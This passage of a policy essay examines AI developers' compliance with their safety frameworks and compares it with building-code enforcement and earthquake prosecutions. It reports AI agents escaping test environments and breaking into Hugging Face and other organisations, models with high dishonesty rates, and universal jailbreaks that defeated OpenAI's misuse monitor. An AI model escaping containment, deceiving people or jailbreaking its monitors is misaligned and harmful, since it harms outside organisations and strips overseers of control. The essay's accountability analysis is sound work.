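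xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, kept the limit in December. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit, according to Gallagher. By April 2026 xAI was using a modified version of the test, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits the limit. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent would not exceed any published limit.

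xAI also set a second limit in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 has no result for that test. It has a rate of zero on a broader set of criminal requests and of 17 percent on a test of harmful multi-step tasks, but neither can stand in for the missing figure. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI met this limit.

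xAI was slow to produce a framework. In its February 2025 *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, it promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six. In July, xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published one in August. The February draft covered only models not yet in development, so it may not have applied to Grok 4.

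### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, is about how to read a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table lists what OpenAI must have in place once a model has High cybersecurity capability. It requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. These last safeguards protect against the model itself misbehaving while OpenAI's staff use it widely.

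The entry has no further condition. But in the neighbouring column on risks, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its controls could undermine its handling of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It conceded in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal use, but argued that no such report was required. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex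 had.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had completed its full review and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous.

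A 2025 summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". The summary tentatively supports the later critics' interpretation, and it is better evidence than either side's account because it was written before anyone had a stake in how the framework was interpreted.

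Another table in the framework, which lists potential responses to abilities that OpenAI is still studying, could support either side. For long-range autonomy, the potential response is to require a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of the main risk areas. This requirement could apply to every model at those levels, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

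The critics' reading is better because the requirement itself is unconditional, and the phrase OpenAI relies on appears only in the description of the risk. OpenAI's reading is still possible. The bigger problem is that OpenAI announced its interpretation in the report for the model the rule would have affected. A builder who finds an unclear clause in a seismic code can ask the building department what it means, but can't decide alone.

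OpenAI's interpretation also depends on whether it can tell that a model has long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to the card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also watched the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out, although working steadily on a task set by a tester is different from running an attack undirected.

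California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating.

### Google's update to Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's article is the source for this quotation and for Google's side of the exchange.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these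 showed the launch was safe.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean the public had used it for seven days without a published evaluation. This is a reasonable guess, but Gallagher has no direct evidence for it.

The identity of the underlying model may matter less than both sides assumed. The quoted clause applies to a material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubles would seem to qualify. Google might reply that better results on puzzles do not make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, but an evaluation is meant to test whether that is true.

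Google may have kept its promise if it ran additional tests before the launch, because the clause, as quoted, applies to testing and not to publishing the results. Only Google knows what the tests covered and when they took place.

### Risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the new laws. The framework sorts risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess each new model in every category and give it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

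OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentions a tier, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 14 September 2026). The Midas Project counted these among at least three violations of SB 53 that year.

OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. On this view, a rating under the Preparedness Framework serves as a tier.

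That defence is much stronger for some of the four categories than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and the company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. A reader can translate those ratings into tiers fairly easily, since the top cyber level has almost the same definition in both documents. The Preparedness Framework has no levels for manipulation or loss of control, so a reader has no ratings to translate for those two categories.

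OpenAI tested Astra for behaviour that bears on loss of control, such as breaking into surrounding systems, but did not state in the cards whether the results put the model in tier one, two or three. It may have assigned tiers internally, but SB 53 requires developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, and a tier seems to be one of those results.

Commercial pressure is a weak explanation for this lapse, because adding four tiers to a system card takes no extra computing power and need not delay a release. An oversight or a reluctance to put a number on loss of control seems more likely. If it was an oversight, a simple outside check of the card against the framework would have caught it.

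### Commitments that companies kept

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Its policy called for these safeguards once a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. The safeguards included tighter protection of the model's weights and filters to block help with such weapons.

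Anthropic assumed the worse case when its tests gave no clear answer. OpenAI could not measure the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex well, but it assumed the better case. Anthropic ran its own tests, so the public evidence that its safeguards met the written standard comes mainly from the company.

OpenAI did keep another part of its promise for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its framework required safeguards against misuse by customers, and OpenAI describes four. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, tracked suspicious accounts and asked heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity.

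Implementing a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works well. Testers working for OpenAI spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the monitor, mostly while it was paired with earlier models. They found six universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection made the remaining risk small enough.

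Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was cautious, but it is weaker evidence that frameworks work. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and then to about 40 more organisations. It raised the total to 150 in June, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Outsiders in a Discord group also got in by guessing the model's web address with the help of a contractor's access. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public in June.

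The danger in this case was cyberattacks, which the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover. Anthropic seems to have restricted the model because it thought this wise, or good for its reputation, not because a threshold required it. The decision is welcome, but different managers could decide otherwise without breaking any rule.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its framework in responding to Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) presented the response as a framework stopping a model. But the pause was only partial, and OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, the level at which the framework calls for a halt. The partial pause could therefore be judged too little or more than the framework required, depending on how strictly the framework is read. Either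 way, the framework probably had some effect, because without the Critical threshold OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to announce its doubts about an unreleased model.

### What the list of cases leaves out

The table sorts the cases by what the public evidence supports. "Disputed reading" means the company complied only if one accepts its interpretation of the rule or its account of what it did.

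| Commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| xAI: dishonesty below 50 percent, Grok Code Fast 1 | Not done |
| OpenAI: tiers for manipulation and loss of control, GPT-5.6 and Astra | Not done in public |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | Not done by 8 of 20 as of December 2025 |
| xAI: update its draft framework within three months | Done late |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards, GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading |
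| Google: new evaluations for Deep Think | Disputed reading |
| OpenAI: tiers for cyber and weapons risks, GPT-5.6 and Astra | Disputed reading |
| OpenAI: halt at Critical, Astra | Disputed reading |
| OpenAI: misuse safeguards, GPT-5.3-Codex | Done |
| xAI: dishonesty below 50 percent, Grok 4.1 Thinking | Done |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards, Claude Opus 4 | Done |
| Anthropic: restricted release of Mythos Preview | Done, but probably not required |

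A compliance rate calculated from this table would be misleading. The Midas Project, whose purpose is to find broken promises, publicised all four of the main disputes, and routine tests run on schedule rarely get press coverage. An engineer who visits only collapsed buildings has the same difficulty estimating how many buildings in a city are sound.

The public knows about kept promises such as ASL-3 and the restrictions on Mythos Preview largely because Anthropic announced them. Companies have a strong incentive to announce decisions that make them look responsible, so the public record of kept promises is selective.

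Secrecy matters even more. Suppose that five companies each release eight models a year, and each company's framework makes ten promises about every release. That makes 400 promises to keep or break. If outsiders can check 40 of them and find four breaches, the observed breach rate is 10 percent. The true rate could be as low as 1 percent, if the companies kept every hidden promise, or as high as 91 percent, if they broke them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the public evidence can't narrow the range much.

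Outsiders are also more likely to catch a breach when a company makes precise commitments and publishes its results. Critics could accuse xAI of a breach because it had published both a numerical limit and a score that exceeded it. If xAI had left out either one, as it did with its test of restricted questions, critics would have had no breach to report. OpenAI appears in the table most often, partly because it publishes long system cards that critics can compare with its frameworks. DeepSeek, which has no framework, does not appear in the table.

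Researchers would get a fairer estimate by choosing the promises before knowing the outcomes, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. A researcher could pick 20 clauses from each framework, wait for the next release and check whether the developer followed each one. For many clauses, especially those on security and internal use, the researcher would need access to company records.

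## What builders and AI developers gain from cutting corners, and what they risk

No company is publicly known to have been fined over any of the disputed model releases. Companies can consider this when they next decide whether to follow their frameworks, much as builders can consider how rarely anyone goes to prison over a weak column.

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh a crime in this way, comparing the gain with the punishment and the chance of receiving it. For a firm that cares only about money, the comparison is a short inequality. The firm follows a rule when

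C < p × S

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that someone will hold the firm to account if it doesn't comply, and S is how much the sanction would then cost the firm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and the fine for omitting it is $5 million. If the chance of a fine is 10 percent, the expected fine is $500,000, and the firm saves money by omitting the safeguard. If the chance is 30 percent, the expected fine is $1.5 million, and complying is cheaper.

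The probability p that a firm pays a penalty is often smaller than it looks, because someone must notice the breach, trace it to the firm, prove it and collect the money. If each step succeeds half the time, p is about 6 percent.

Many builders and AI researchers would follow a safety rule even if nobody could punish them. The inequality describes those who wouldn't, and in a competitive market they put pressure on everyone else because they can charge less or move faster.

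### Why weak columns can be profitable

A family viewing a finished flat can judge the kitchen and the view, but not the spacing of the steel ties inside the columns. They could hire an engineer to scan the columns, but in a block of 30 flats they would pay the whole bill for a check that benefits all 30 households.

In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof described how buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer the same price for both, so the owners of good cars stop selling. A builder who pays for proper ties can't charge extra for them either, and a rival who leaves out every second tie can charge less.

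An earthquake strong enough to expose a weak column is also likely to come after the builder has sold the building. Many codes use a benchmark of strong shaking that has a 10 percent chance of occurring in 50 years, or about 0.2 percent a year. If a builder owns a block for two years, from the first pour to the last sale, the chance of such shaking in that time is only about 0.4 percent. After the sale, a collapse costs the builder nothing unless the builder is still legally liable.

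In the table, a builder saves $100,000 by using fewer ties and weaker concrete. The last column gives the penalty that would cancel out this saving if strong shaking always exposed the defects and a court always imposed the penalty.

| Years the builder answers for the block | Chance of strong shaking | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | $24 million |
| 10 | 2.1% | $4.8 million |
| 50 | 10% | $1 million |

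In practice, strong shaking exposes only some of the faults. In Hatay, one of the provinces hardest hit by the 2023 Turkish earthquakes, 29,997 buildings had gone through the inspection system that Turkey introduced in 2001. Only 98 collapsed, according to *Never on the stand* (2024), The New Arab's year-long investigation of the trials that followed. If a fifth of the inspected buildings broke the code, only about one in 60 of those fell, even assuming they accounted for all 98 collapses. Every penalty in the table would then have to be about 60 times as large. A builder who answers for the block for ten years would have to face a penalty of roughly $290 million to cancel out a saving of $100,000. This somewhat overstates the problem, since a heavily damaged building that stays up can also lead to a claim, but no realistic correction would bring the penalty within an ordinary builder's means.

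Penalties also deter less when they come late. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a $1 million penalty in 25 years is equivalent to a penalty of about $92,000 today.

An inspector can find the missing ties before the concrete is poured, so the builder's risk of being caught no longer depends on an earthquake. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a penalty of $200,000 is enough to deter the builder, and tearing out and rebuilding several columns could cost nearly that much. Whether the inspector reports the fault may depend on who pays for the inspection.

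### Trials after the 2023 Turkish earthquakes

On 10 February 2023, four days after the earthquakes, Turkey's justice ministry sent prosecutors a letter telling them to speed up their investigations into the collapsed buildings and gather the names of contractors, surveyors and other private individuals. Within days, prosecutors' offices had filed more than 300 arrest warrants, mostly for contractors, architects and engineers. The letter contained no explicit instructions on investigating public officials.

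Law 4483 gives officials a protection that builders lack, because a prosecutor needs permission to investigate an official for something done in the course of duty. Depending on the official's rank, that permission has to come from a governor, a minister or the president.

The New Arab examined about a dozen case files from Hatay and Gaziantep provinces and repeatedly found the same sequence. Experts named officials as partly responsible, and prosecutors moved those officials into a separate file. The private defendants then went on trial while the officials' file was on hold pending permission. Lawyers told the reporters that Law 4483 does not require prosecutors to split a case in this way. The lawyers feared that once a court had blamed the contractor, a later judge would be reluctant to blame anyone else.

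The indictment for the İlke Apartmanı, a nine-storey block in Antakya, lists 49 dead. Experts found a local mayor and a deputy planning director partly at fault. In March 2024, more than a year after the collapse, a lawyer checked the file on the two officials for the reporters and found it empty.

Twenty-five people died at the Gözde Apartmanı in Gaziantep province. The defendants include the engineer who wrote the soil report. The engineer had warned of shallow groundwater and recommended a deep foundation. Work on the building began two years before the municipality received the report, yet no municipal official was on trial by late 2024. The district governor allowed an investigation of one manager in August 2023, but lawyers saw no progress in the following year.

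Fault was also hard to prove. The Ilgım Apartmanı in Antakya was only three years old when it fell. Investigators took too few samples from the rubble, and crews had cleared the site by the time anyone recognised the mistake. The experts blamed the size of the earthquake and found nobody responsible, so prosecutors closed the case. The experts may have been right, since the shaking in Antakya exceeded the usual design level for most buildings, but there are too few samples to tell.

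Even after a conviction, families may receive little money. Many contractors face claims over several buildings at once and have lost everything they owned, according to a lawyer in Antakya. Economists call such firms judgment-proof, because raising a penalty beyond what a firm owns changes nothing. Families cannot receive compensation until the criminal case ends, and appeals can take nearly five years. The New Arab reported that ordinary claims earned 24 percent interest a year, with inflation above 50 percent. At those rates, a claim loses about 60 percent of its real value in five years. After the 1999 earthquake near Istanbul, some cases continued until the legal time limit expired.

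These files show how a case can stall, but not how often this happens. The reporters relied heavily on lawyers who were pressing for prosecutions, and they looked at two of the eleven affected provinces. In January 2024, Human Rights Watch and a Turkish organisation, Citizens' Assembly, asked the authorities how many requests to prosecute officials they had received and approved, but most public bodies refused to say.

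A later verdict shows that convicting officials is possible. The trial over the Ezgi Apartment in Kahramanmaraş, where 35 people died, ended in September 2026, three and a half years after the collapse. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court in quake zone frees column-cutters despite 35 deaths* gives the sentences:

| Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two bakery operators who had cut columns | 8 years each, then release under judicial control |
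| Technical supervisor of the building | 6 years and 8 months, and a two-year professional ban |
| Two heads of municipal planning departments | 4 years, 5 months and 10 days each |
| Civil engineer, architect and construction technician | 4 years, 5 months and 10 days each |
| Interior designer, mechanical engineer and former municipal architect | Acquitted |

Prosecutors had sought 876 years and six months for the bakery operators, arguing that they acted with probable intent. In Turkish law, this roughly means they foresaw deaths and accepted the risk. The court instead found conscious negligence, which roughly means they foresaw the danger but trusted it would not come about. Relatives of the dead protested the verdict.

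Eight years in prison is hard to value in money, and many builders would fear it more than any fine. But a builder looking at these cases in 2026 can see that a prison sentence requires an earthquake, a collapse, well-preserved evidence and a court that reaches a verdict in time. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and here the likelihood is very low.

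### Seller liability in Chile

Chile's building law deals with some of these problems by making one party liable for the whole building. Under article 18 of the general law on planning and construction, the owner who first sells a building is liable for damage caused by its defects, for ten years if the defects are structural. The seller can recover the money from the architect, engineer or contractor at fault, but the buyer doesn't have to work out who that was.

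The rule raises p in the inequality. A developer whose liability would have ended after two years is now liable for ten, and a buyer has less to prove. The developer also has a reason to check the contractor's work while the steel is still visible.

On 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, one of the largest ever recorded, struck central Chile. It killed more than 500 people, many in the tsunami that followed. Only a handful of the country's thousands of modern multi-storey buildings collapsed, but dozens more suffered severe damage. The best known collapse was Alto Río, a new 15-storey block in Concepción, which toppled and killed eight residents.

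The liability rule alone does not explain this result. Chilean engineers rely heavily on concrete shear walls, which make buildings stiff and tolerant of errors. Chile also has large earthquakes so often that most engineers, officials and buyers have lived through one. Comparing Chile with Turkey therefore has the same problem as comparing Paso Robles with Bam.

The table above also suggests that ten years of liability is not enough by itself, since the penalty would still have to be very large. The rule probably has more effect through claims over ordinary defects. A moderate earthquake or a few years of settling can open cracks that lead to a claim, and both are far more common than a collapse. Chile's frequent earthquakes make such claims more likely than they would be under the same law in a country with fewer earthquakes.

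Seller liability also depends on the seller still having money. If a developer sets up a separate company for each block and closes it after the last sale, the buyers have nobody to sue.

An AI developer that runs its models on its own computers is in some ways easier to hold responsible than a builder. It never hands the model over, so a failure in the second or third year is still its own. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to a builder who sells the building and leaves.

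### The pressure to find that a model is safe

For an AI developer, most of the burden of complying is delay. A company that must build new safeguards before releasing a model loses sales while it waits, and may permanently lose customers to a competitor. Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards meant a pause of unknown length.

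Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who defended Anthropic's decision to drop that commitment in February 2026, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's justifications for the new policy was the same argument, that the company had an incentive not to declare it had reached a threshold because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards.

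Karnofsky was arguing for a change, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's drawbacks. But few companies volunteer that a safety rule pushed their own staff towards convenient answers, and the admission is more believable because it is unflattering. His assurance that no bad decisions followed is weaker evidence, because people under pressure often don't notice how it affects their judgement.

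Because an AI developer judges its own test results, it has an easier way to avoid expensive safeguards than openly breaking its framework. It can conclude that the model is just below the threshold at which those safeguards are required. A team can reach this conclusion without lying if a result is ambiguous, by asking for one more test or giving more weight to the reassuring evidence.

A doubtful classification is also much harder to punish than an open breach. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible because capability tests are uncertain, but it means a prosecutor would have to show that the classification was unreasonable or that the company didn't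 believe it.

AI developers don't always give in to the pressure to cut corners. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 when its tests could not rule out the dangerous capability. But the safeguards were ready and the release went ahead, so Anthropic gave up far less than it would have by pausing.

Anthropic's solution was to reduce the consequences of an honest answer. If crossing a threshold no longer forces a pause, staff have less reason to avoid declaring that it has been crossed, and the company's reports may become more candid. But a candid report then obliges the company to do less.

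How much a developer loses by complying also depends on what its competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer that had to wait a month would lose much less if its competitors had to wait the same month. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher treats Anthropic's change of policy as support for that prediction, which has held up well on this point.

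### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a safeguard that would delay its next model and cost the company $100 million. Suppose also that releasing the model without the safeguard carries a 20 percent chance of a sanction. The developer complies only if the sanction exceeds $500 million, because 20 percent of $500 million is $100 million.

A late release could plausibly cost an AI company $100 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, about the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, takes in around $55 million a day. If the delay reduced that by a tenth, the company would lose about $100 million in 18 days.

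Under SB 53, the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

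| Maximum sanction | Expected sanction at 20% | Chance needed to outweigh $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, earlier version: $10 million | $2 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion: $600 million | $120 million | 17% |

At that rate, a delay costs the company $1 million in less than five hours, so delaying a release by one day would cost more than a fine under SB 53, even if the fine were guaranteed. One bad release could involve several violations, such as skipping a safeguard, publishing a misleading statement about it and leaving a result out of the risk report. But the state would have to prove 500 violations, each with the maximum fine, to reach $500 million.

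The European maximum is only just large enough. If the chance of a sanction fell from 20 to 15 percent, the expected fine would be $90 million, and the company would again save money by breaking its promise. The same would be true if regulators imposed half the maximum, as they might for a first offence. A maximum set as a percentage has the advantage of growing with the company, unlike a fixed sum.

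Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for departing from its framework even if nobody gets hurt, which is an advantage over trials of builders that come only after a disaster. A small fine can deter violations if it is nearly certain and the safeguard costs little. A $1 million fine is probably enough to get a developer to include a required table in a system card, but it is far too small to get one to delay a release.

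### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped one of OpenAI's test environments and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents, in the largest test of enforcement so far.

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, its own AI safety law. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify without causing harm,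 but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm before they passed the bill.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and more general laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat breaches of other laws as unlawful practices, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case.

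Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. The court has not yet ruled on any of Bonta's claims. If it accepts them, the incident would be mainly a case of OpenAI breaking its own rules rather than having weak ones.

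Using consumer law in this way gives a published safety promise some legal force even where no AI law applies, because a company that breaks its promise may be deceiving its customers. It may also encourage companies to promise less or word their promises more vaguely.

#### What OpenAI could lose

California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to stop the practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

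The total civil penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has acknowledged to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the SB 53 maximum for a single violation. If the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of that size, about $302 million, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising.

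The court order could matter more than the money. If a judge barred OpenAI from certain tests until it had better isolation, the company would face the kind of delay it might have hoped to avoid by testing quickly. Such a sanction also grows with the value of the work it stops.

#### Why the chance of a sanction is hard to estimate

Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, outsiders knew of at most about a third of the incidents. Some may have been trivial, so the figures don't show that OpenAI hid serious ones. But they give a rare indication of how much happens inside a developer that the public can't see.

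A developer may also fail to notice a breach. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Investigators then depend on the company for evidence. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI answered it with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In Antakya, the evidence disappeared when crews cleared the rubble. OpenAI's records presumably still exist, and a court can order the company to hand them over, so the state has a better chance of finding out what happened than the families from the Ilgım Apartmanı had.

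OpenAI denies the accusation that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The spokesperson also said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

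That second point has some force. If several labs have similar failures, a state that sues one of them may be punishing the company that attracted the most attention instead of the most careless one. Other developers would also learn a poor lesson if OpenAI's admissions to investigators became the main evidence against it while quieter companies escaped. But the argument doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public, because whether its statements about monitoring were true doesn't depend on what other labs did.

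California acted much faster than the Turkish courts. It filed suit four months after the attack, though a final judgment could still take years.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

Anthropic disclosed a failure similar to OpenAI's. During testing, one of its models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October 2026, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

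By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The 3 percent fine may not apply to either incident, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the testing in which both happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, developers would face no fine for such failures. They would then have a financial reason to be less careful with experimental models than with released ones, even though experimental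 models are often more powerful and have fewer safeguards.

### Customers, staff and reputation

A company that breaks a safety promise may lose sales as well as pay a fine. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, losing 1 percent of its sales for a year would cost $200 million, or 200 times the SB 53 maximum. If there were an even chance that the public would find out, the expected loss would be $100 million, the same as the cost of the delay in the example above. Even a mild reaction from customers could therefore cancel out the gain from avoiding the delay, which the Californian fine is too small to do.

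Customers probably would not react this way. People who live in a badly built block have good reason to care about its columns but cannot check them. An AI customer can read a system card, or at least a news article about one, but often has less reason to care, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in OpenAI's test. A business that uses the model to write software may be glad to get it a month earlier.

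Some customers do have reason to care, such as a bank or hospital that gives an AI agent access to its own systems. It would suffer directly if the agent misbehaved, and it is large enough to ask for evidence before signing a contract. Losing such contracts could become a strong sanction if these buyers asked for proof that a developer had followed its framework instead of accepting a general promise of safety, which would give them little evidence.

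Reputation matters to developers, since they publicise the commitments they keep. But looking careful also helps a company's reputation, and this can conflict with being careful. A company that reports its own accidents gives its critics material, while one that looks less hard for accidents has fewer to report. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating breaches that companies report themselves more leniently than those investigators discover.

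Staff may be a more effective check than customers because they can see what happens inside the company. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can find another job within days, which gives them more influence than a steel fixer has on a building site. Some chose an employer partly for its safety promises. When Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader said that ending the commitment to pause broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Another recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

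Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises. That forum's readers care far more about AI safety than most people, so their anger is a poor guide to how the wider workforce felt. Their comments also don't show how many employees left, if any did.

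Employees often have a financial reason to oppose delays. Many hold shares in the company, so they too lose money if a delay reduces its value. An unhappy researcher may also find that the only comparable jobs are at competitors with weaker safety promises. In that case, leaving would hurt the employer without making the next model safer, while a researcher who stays can at least object before the release.

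## When the inspected party hires the inspector

Employees who own shares in an AI company may lose money if they successfully object to a release. An outside inspector owns no shares, but may lose the next contract by objecting if the company decides who gets it.

Suppose a builder who puts up four apartment blocks a year pays a private firm $15,000 to inspect each one. On the first block, the firm's engineer finds that the steel ties in the columns are too far apart and makes the crew redo them, which costs the builder $20,000 and delays the project by a week. The builder hires a different firm for the next block. By insisting on the rule, the first firm has lost up to $60,000 a year in fees. If its engineer had approved the columns, the firm would probably never have faced any consequences, because an earthquake strong enough to reveal the defect might not come for decades.

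When builders choose their inspectors, standards can fall even if no inspector takes a bribe or becomes more lenient. Suppose 100 builders are split equally among ten inspection firms, eight strict and two lenient, and each year one in ten of the strict firms' clients moves to a lenient firm. The lenient firms start with 20 builders and have 53 after five years, so most new blocks now get a lenient inspection.

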